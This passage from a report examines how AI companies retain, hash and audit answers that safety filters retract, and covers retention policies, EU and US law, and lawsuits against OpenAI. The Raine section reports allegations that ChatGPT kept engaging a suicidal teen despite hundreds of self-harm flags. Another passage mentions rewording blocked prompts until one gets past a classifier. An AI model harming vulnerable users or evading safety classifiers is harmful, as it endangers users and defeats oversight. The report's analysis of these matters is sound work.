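The provider knows the classifier's version and score, while the developer knows which notice appeared. They can match these records only if both store the same request ID. A developer who checks answers with OpenAI's moderation endpoint can't rely on OpenAI for the score later, because OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring log for that endpoint.

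Logging can interfere with streaming. Journey of the Geek's *The Challenge of Logging Azure OpenAI Stream Completions* describes a 2023 test in which a Microsoft gateway logged streamed answers, and the app received nothing until the model had finished. The post suggests logging in the app instead, or in a separate program behind the gateway, but notes that logging in the app leaves developers to enforce it on themselves.

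Relying on the developer for the notice and the confirmation is a weakness, because the developer may be the company the user is complaining about. But the developer still has to supply both, because a separate program has no access to the user's screen.

### Full text, a locked copy or a hash

| What the company stores | Can it show what the user received? | Can it recheck the decision? | What does a thief get? |
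|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Yes | Yes | Everything |
| Encrypted copy with restricted access | Yes, if someone with the key opens it | Yes | Nothing readable without the key |
| Hash and metadata | Only if somebody saved the text | No | The metadata, and any text short enough to guess |

A hash is a fingerprint of the text, like the one Anthropic uses for routing. The company can't recover the dose from the hash alone, but if the father saved the answer, it can hash his copy and compare the two hashes. A match confirms that the app sent exactly those words.

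The match also has to be exact. If he retypes a screenshot and leaves out a comma, the hash will be completely different. Hashing each sentence separately would let him confirm the sentence that gives the dose even if he lost the rest. Google turns logs from one of its models into "anonymized shingles". Shingles are usually short, overlapping runs of text that a program can use to find similar passages as well as identical ones.

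A plain hash gives a short secret little protection. A ten-digit phone number has 10 billion possible values, so a machine that computes a billion hashes a second could try them all in 10 seconds and recover the number. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this unless the thief also gets the key. A plain hash is safer for a long, unusual passage, such as a dangerous laboratory procedure, which nobody could guess in full.

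An encrypted copy is the best choice while a complaint is still likely, because a reviewer can read the answer and run the classifier on it again. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes most of the necessary controls. Staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after a safety flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Microsoft's reviewers look up individual request IDs from secure workstations and need a manager's approval each time.

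The customer can also control access to the record. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across a customer's related requests. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. A customer who wants to appeal can share the text. This lets a bank or hospital keep its text private from the AI supplier's staff, but the photographer isn't OpenAI's customer and would depend on the app's developer to keep the text and send it in.

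### What the providers keep now

| Service | What the company keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, by default | Prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Anthropic, flagged chats | Prompts and answers | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, flagged chats | Safety scores | Up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days |
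| Microsoft, models sold through Azure | A sample of prompts and answers when it detects possible abuse | No period given |
| Google, Gemini API and AI Studio | Prompts, context and answers | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Suspicious prompts | Up to 90 days |

None of these periods is specific to retractions. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* applies the longer limits to chats that Anthropic's automated systems flag as violations, and its *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets the same limits for business customers. Neither page specifies whether every mid-stream block counts as a flag.

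If Anthropic keeps a chat and its score for the maximum time allowed, it will hold the score for five years after deleting the chat that could show whether the score was right. Someone disputing the score in the third year would no longer have the chat as evidence. Reporting a mistake with a thumbs-down can also lengthen retention, because Anthropic keeps the related data for five years.

In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Simon (2025) noted that an archived policy from September 2024 had a 30-day limit on data retention that had since disappeared. A Microsoft employee replied that the company still kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days. That reply is a weaker assurance than a published policy, and it is now almost two years old.

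When users complained in March 2026 that Google's AI Studio was erasing their stories, a Google employee asked for a screen recording. Under the 55-day retention policy in Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company should already have had the erased text. But only authorised staff can open that text, and only to enforce Google's policies. It also wouldn't have shown what the browser displayed, which was what the users were complaining about. Google would have deleted the first affected answers in early May, while the complaints continued into November.

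For most of its own models, Google Cloud logs only suspicious prompts. Those logs would contain the photographer's question but not the answer the app retracted.

### What zero data retention leaves behind

Zero data retention, which providers offer only to approved business customers, has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can know that a customer's request looked dangerous but can't check why. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

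In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days of data storage for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the strongest models, even for customers who previously had zero retention. It argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when someone keeps rewording a blocked prompt until a version gets through. In its risk report, quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

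PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that on 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which allow safety monitoring without human review by Anthropic. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, though Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that they pay for that storage. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications.

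OpenAI can similarly withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice. One replacement stores encrypted logs that OpenAI's staff are not allowed to read unless the law requires it. Another, reserved for severe risks, lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

Individuals get none of these choices. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that zero retention never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans.

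### Laws that require a record

The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, school admissions and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary photography app isn't high-risk, so these rules don't require it to log anything.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including those that help identify risks. It specifies what the records must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. If a hiring tool withdrew part of its assessment of a candidate, that would probably be a relevant event, but the article doesn't explicitly require a record of the withdrawn words.

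The Act uses "provider" for the company that puts the hiring tool on the market and "deployer" for the employer that uses it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the matching duty for deployers. OpenAI's log may disappear after 30 days, so a company that builds a hiring tool on its API should write its own.

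These duties don't apply yet. The amending regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the three articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly. The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep data it needs to check compliance.

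American law requires companies to keep one narrow kind of content. Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Since May 2024, a company that files a report has had to preserve the report's contents for one year, up from 90 days, so keeping only a hash isn't enough. The company must store the contents securely and limit who can see them, so they don't belong in an ordinary retraction log.

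### Laws that limit it

By contrast, Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs it. It doesn't set a number of days. A company could probably justify keeping the father's answer for a month in case he complains, but it couldn't justify keeping it just because it might be useful one day.

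Article 17 lets people demand that a company erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it. It has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, so the photographer couldn't use it to have a log erased if the AI Act required the log or somebody needed it for a lawsuit.

These laws conflict less than they seem to. A hiring tool could keep the times, category and result for six months and delete the withdrawn text after one month, unless the text is needed to understand the risk. The GDPR would still apply to the remaining data, because a score linked to an account is personal data.

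### Can a user demand the withdrawn text?

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to the personal data a company holds about them, whether or not it is still on their screen. A company therefore can't refuse a request for that data merely because it withdrew the answer.

It is harder to decide whether the answer is about the user. The father's probably is, if it mentions his daughter's weight and symptoms. General advice about lenses looks less personal. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam script were personal data about the candidate. By analogy, if a company stores the photographer's answer under his account and uses it to judge whether he broke the rules, the answer relates to him too. He has a good argument for seeing the three sentences, and a stronger one for seeing the category and score attached to his account.

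A copy provided under Article 15 must not harm other people's rights, so the violent former husband can't use the right to recover his former wife's address. The right also doesn't entitle someone to a method for making a pathogen just because the company stored the method beside their name. In both cases, the company could disclose the rest of the record and describe what it left out.

People who never used the app also have rights. The hall's manager could ask for the accusation that he steals from his guests. The company could find it by searching its stored text for his name, but not if it had kept only a hash of the whole answer.

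A company may delete a record before it answers a valid request for it. It normally has one month to reply and can extend this by two more for complex requests. If the photographer asks on day 20 and the company deletes the text on day 30, a reply on day 45 could meet the deadline without including the text. The company should preserve the record as soon as he asks.

### The case for deleting early

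The best privacy argument against keeping retracted answers is that most retractions can be mistaken. The filter described earlier made 2,898 retractions per million answers, 1,998 of them mistaken. On a service with a million answers a day, two years of retracted answers would come to about 2.1 million, of which about 1.5 million would be harmless. The service would mostly be storing the conversations of people who did nothing wrong, labelled as violations, rather than evidence of wrongdoing.

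Conversations with retracted output are unusually sensitive. Safety filters flag sex, violence, self-harm and drugs, so a store of these conversations would hold questions from rape survivors, suicidal teenagers and people frightened of their partners. If stolen, it would be more useful for blackmail than a random sample of everyone's chats. Users who saw the text disappear may also reasonably believe it has been deleted.

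In some countries, keeping a record of retractions puts users in danger. A log of DeepSeek's retractions would effectively be a list of people who asked about Tiananmen Square or the Uyghurs. Restricting access to the log offers little protection if the government can demand it. Even where nobody misuses the log, people who know it exists may stop asking about an illness or an abusive marriage.

Companies need some history to catch people who spread an attack over many requests. But Anthropic used that argument for a 30-day window, and it doesn't by itself justify keeping every flagged chat for two years. A longer period is easier to defend for violations that a person has confirmed. If a review finds that the flag was wrong, the company should delete the score along with the text.

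A sensible default would be to keep an encrypted copy of the full record for 30 days. After that, the company would replace the text with a keyed hash and keep the other fields for six months, then reduce them to counts that don't identify anyone. An open complaint, an access request or a legal duty would pause deletion of only the record it concerns. The notice should tell the user the deadline and include a button to extend it.

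Keeping records for thirty days works badly for the hall's manager, who might not hear about the accusation until the spring. By then, he could see it only if the photographer had saved a copy. Keeping flagged accusations against named people for a year would help him, but it would also preserve the accusation he wants gone, so the company should restrict access to that copy more than to its other records and delete it if he asks.

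## What can courts and auditors establish afterwards?

A court can order a company to keep deleted chats and hand over millions of chat logs. These logs are better evidence of what a model wrote than of what appeared on a user's screen. Two lawsuits against OpenAI involve such records, though neither is about retracted text. In one, publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In the other, parents allege that OpenAI's classifiers repeatedly flagged their son's conversations and that the company never stopped the conversations.

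### An order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep its output logs, the stored record of what ChatGPT writes. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation", but she asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

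By May, OpenAI still hadn't told the court whether it would set those chats aside without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May therefore directed it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that Wang soon declined to reconsider because she thought it too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate.

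MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that Wang wanted to learn whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. District Judge Sidney Stein kept the preservation order in force in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright. The inference is weak, because people also delete chats about their health or their marriages, but nobody could test it once the chats were gone.

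The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), entered on 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed website domains, wherever the users were.

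If the photographer had used ChatGPT in June 2025, seen three sentences disappear and then deleted the chat, the order would have required OpenAI to keep any copy of those sentences in its logs. Sentences that the system never logged would still have been lost. OpenAI could have deleted the copy that autumn if the photographer was in Berlin, but not if she was in Boston. An app that promises to delete withdrawn text after 30 days should therefore add that a court may order it to keep the text longer.

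### Reading 20 million conversations

The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. They accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a start, but OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample and offered to search for conversations involving the publishers instead. Wang rejected that offer, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

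One reason was that chats without any copied articles could also matter to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that Wang considered sufficient for users' privacy: a sample far smaller than the tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties use the material. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) challenged her decision and a later order to give the same 20 million conversations to the plaintiffs in a related class action. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026.

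Someone who sees only the withdrawn answers can't tell how often the product withdraws answers or how many similar ones it left alone.

Much of the public information about the sample's quality comes from the publishers suing OpenAI, who asked the court on 9 July 2026 to punish the company for its handling of the evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May order and had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample as a result. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. An AI tool had made 19 billion redactions in the first version OpenAI handed over. Wang called that version unusable, and the company produced one with fewer redactions a week before the fact-finding stage ended.

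Replacing deleted conversations can distort a sample even if the company picks the replacements at random. Suppose 1% of surviving conversations contain a copied article, but 5% of deleted ones do. If deleted conversations made up 5% of the original sample, its true rate was 1.2%. With replacements, the rate falls to 1%, which understates the copying by a sixth.

OpenAI disputes the publishers' account. In August it told the court that they were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The sanctions motion appears to be undecided. In early November the publishers were also waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which can settle claims without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

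Filters can distort this kind of evidence too. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In a filing quoted in MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In*, the publishers claim that after they sued, OpenAI added filters aimed specifically at their work. If they are right, asking ChatGPT for one of their articles today reveals little about what it would have written in 2023.

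Retractions would add to the distortion. The publishers would undercount the copying if the log showed only the final screen. If it included everything the model generated without marking what was retracted, they would overstate how much readers could keep.

### When does routine deletion become a problem?

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence. It applies when a company should have kept information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and can't restore it or replace it from another source. The rule doesn't prohibit routine deletion.

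If the loss harms the other side, the court can do what is necessary to repair that harm, such as stopping the company from relying on an incomplete log. The court can impose harsher penalties only if it finds that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. It may then presume that the missing text was unfavourable to the company, tell the jury to do the same, or decide the case against the company. The publishers want the court to accept as established that ChatGPT's logs contained substantial copying of their work, and they argue that OpenAI's conduct also meets the test for intent.

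The duty to keep evidence begins when a company knows, or should know, that it may matter in a lawsuit. Say an app withdraws the father's wrong dose on 1 March and is due to delete its copy on 31 March. If his lawyer writes on 12 March, the company must suspend that deletion. If the lawyer's first letter arrives on 10 April, the company probably did nothing wrong by deleting the copy, unless it had reason to expect a claim before then, for example because 20 other parents had complained about the same dose. The rule applies to both sides, so the father must also keep his phone and his screenshots.

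A company gets no special protection because its app automatically deletes the server's copy of an answer when it clears the screen. Before any dispute, that design is probably lawful unless another law requires a record. Once people threaten to sue over such answers, the company has to turn off deletion for them, which it can do only if its engineers have built a way to single them out.

Data can also become practically useless without being deleted. News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs on at least 24 occasions, making them unsearchable. A court might not consider these logs lost, since they could be decompressed at some expense. The plaintiffs also say OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days before deleting or compressing them, so the same search may be much easier in the first month than in the second.

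### Scores and transcripts in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a California state court on 26 August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They say that 181 of these scored above 50% and 23 above 90%, and that OpenAI never stopped a conversation. They also allege that the last image Adam uploaded, which should have caused alarm, scored 0%.

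The meaning of these numbers depends on details the complaint leaves out. A system set to intervene at 90% would have acted on 23 messages, and one set at 50% on 181. The complaint says OpenAI's own systems recorded the scores, but it doesn't explain how the family obtained them. It attributes the 0% to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. If the family's lawyers ran saved messages through that tool later, the results would show what a classifier could detect, but they might differ from OpenAI's original scores. A dated log entry with the classifier's version would show whether OpenAI recorded these scores at the time.

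Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that a "full reading" of the chat history shows ChatGPT didn't cause the teen's death, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the original complaint had quoted selective portions of the chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. By 17 December, the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. No court appears to have ruled on which account is right.

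Both sets of figures could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still write dangerous things, and counting messages of either kind doesn't establish what caused a death. A judge or jury would need to read the exchanges in order, including those no classifier flagged. A company that stored only flagged messages would lose the context OpenAI is relying on.

According to the complaint, his parents learned about the conversations by searching his devices. If ChatGPT had erased its most dangerous answers after displaying them, his parents might have found a conversation with the most important parts missing, and OpenAI would have held the only copies. OpenAI could have used a record of those erasures to show that its safeguards acted, and the family could have used it to show that the company's systems had detected the danger and let the conversation continue.

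The family sued 137 days after Adam's death. If the company had kept a locked copy for only 30 days, it would have expired by 11 May, and it is unreasonable to expect grieving parents to find the chats and send a legal letter within a month. When a product withdraws text about suicide from someone who appears to be at risk, keeping the locked copy for a year is more sensible, even though this is worse for privacy.

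### Proving what was on the screen

If the father has a screenshot of the wrong dose but the company's log contains only a refusal, he has to establish that the model wrote the dose, the app sent it, and his phone displayed it.

Getting the screenshot before a US federal court is fairly easy. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the person presenting it claims. The user's own testimony that he took the screenshot might be enough. Persuading a jury that it is genuine is harder, because anyone can change the words on a web page in an ordinary browser before taking a screenshot, or have an AI tool produce the whole image. The company can point this out without accusing the user of doing either.

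| What survives | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A screenshot from before the removal | The words, if it is genuine | Whether the app later withdrew them |
| A screenshot from after the removal | The notice, if there was one | What the notice replaced |
| A screen recording | The words, the removal and the time between | Whether anyone edited it |
| The server's log | What the app sent, and when | Whether the phone displayed it |
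| The user's memory | That something disappeared | The exact words |

The best proof combines two of these that nobody could easily have coordinated. If the father's screenshot matches a stored answer word for word, and the server sent that answer a few seconds before he took the picture, forgery is very unlikely, because he would have had to guess the model's exact wording. The original image file is better evidence than a copy sent through a messaging app, which may have lost the time and device details.

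Without a log, he could ask an expert to put the same question to the model again. If the wrong dose comes back, it shows that the model could have produced it. A failure to reproduce it proves much less than it seems to. When something never happens in a number of independent trials, a useful estimate of the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, is:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

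If a thousand reruns never produce the wrong dose, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Even at 0.1%, about ten of every 10,000 parents who asked the question would receive a wrong dose. The reruns also need the same model, the same hidden instructions from the developer and the same earlier messages. By the time of a trial, the company may have replaced the model or its filter.

Corroboration from other people can make up for a missing log, as it did when several testers recorded DeepSeek's retractions. The father's situation is closer to that of Kevin Roose, who could only describe Bing's deleted messages, but the father has no newspaper to back his account.

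### What should auditors measure?

A court reconstructs one conversation. An auditor wants to know how the product treats everyone, and can learn a lot from five measures.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction rate | Retracted answers ÷ all answers displayed | It falls if the app starts stopping answers partway instead of erasing them |
| Delay | Time from the first violating word appearing to its removal | An average hides the slowest cases |
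| Exposed text | Violating characters displayed before the removal | Someone has to decide where the violation began |
| Error rate | Mistaken retractions ÷ retractions reviewed | It leaves out violations the filter missed |
| Reversals | Retractions overturned ÷ retractions contested | Most users never complain |

If 99 retractions take one second and one takes five minutes, the average is about four seconds, although none of them took that long or close to it. Auditors should therefore ask for the typical delay and the delays of the slowest 1%. Reversal rates can also mislead. In the earlier example of a million answers and 1,998 mistaken retractions, suppose 40 of the affected users complain and the company agrees with 30 of them. It has reversed 75% of the contested decisions but only 1.5% of its mistakes.

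Only the error rate and the exposed text require someone to read the original answers, and a modest sample is enough to estimate the error rate. For a result that is accurate to within 5 percentage points, 95% of the time, the calculation is:

answers to review = 3.84 × share mistaken × share correct ÷ 0.05²

With 69% of retractions mistaken, auditors need a sample of about 329 answers, which would take five and a half hours to review at a minute each. For separate figures on Persian and English, or on medicine and violence, they need a sample of that size for each.

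Finding the violations that the filter missed takes far more reading. In the same example, 100 of them are among the 997,102 answers that the filter did not retract, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one on average. Auditors can work more efficiently by reading many answers that scored just below the filter's limit and a smaller random sample of the rest, then weighting the results by each group's share of the answers.

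The publishers' complaints about the 20 million conversations suggest that an auditor should choose the records at random and that the company should freeze them the same day, before its ordinary deletion schedule removes any. Redaction also needs limits. If a tool removes every name and number, a reviewer can't tell whether an answer accused the hall's manager of theft or gave a child the wrong dose. It would be better to let auditors read the originals on the company's own secure machines and take away only the counts.

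Auditors also need to know what the entries in a log mean. According to the sanctions motion, OpenAI told the publishers in March 2025 that it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs, and none about its classifiers.

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave independent evaluators access in late 2026, but it is unclear whether that access covers records of retracted answers. Access to a company's models and staff doesn't necessarily include its customers' conversations. An evaluator checking whether a model is dangerous may also never ask how many photographers had harmless answers retracted. For customers with zero data retention, the original answers may no longer exist.

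### Which model was the auditor testing?

Outside testers who don't have a company's logs can run the product and record the results, but they need to confirm that the model they meant to test is the one that answered. Inspect, a tool for testing AI models from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets them check this for Anthropic's newer models. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, each log entry names the model requested and the model that answered, and a marker in the text shows where one took over from the other. Inspect also records when Anthropic sent a request straight to the fallback model because of an earlier block.

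Distinguishing blocked tasks from failed ones can change a test's result. Suppose a tester gives Claude Fable 5 a set of 100 security tasks. The classifier blocks 20, and the model completes 60 of the other 80. By default, Inspect will usually score each blocked task as zero, the same as a genuine failure, so the result is 60%. If the tester allows a fallback to Opus 4.8 and it completes 10 of the blocked tasks, the result rises to 70%. If the tester counts only the 80 tasks that weren't blocked, Fable 5 scores 75%. When a published score omits the number of blocked tasks, readers can't tell which of the three it is.

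Testers can set Inspect to treat a block as an error instead of a wrong answer. The first block then ends the whole test unless they also set an option to record the error and continue. The error includes whatever the model had written before the block, so a tester's program can save the partial text.

When a fallback model answers, Anthropic doesn't report the category of the original block to Inspect. A tester can count how often Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 but can't tell from the log whether the classifier flagged a possible cyberattack or biological weapon. The category is available only if the response ends in a refusal, so a tester who wants to know the reason for a block has to run the test without a fallback.
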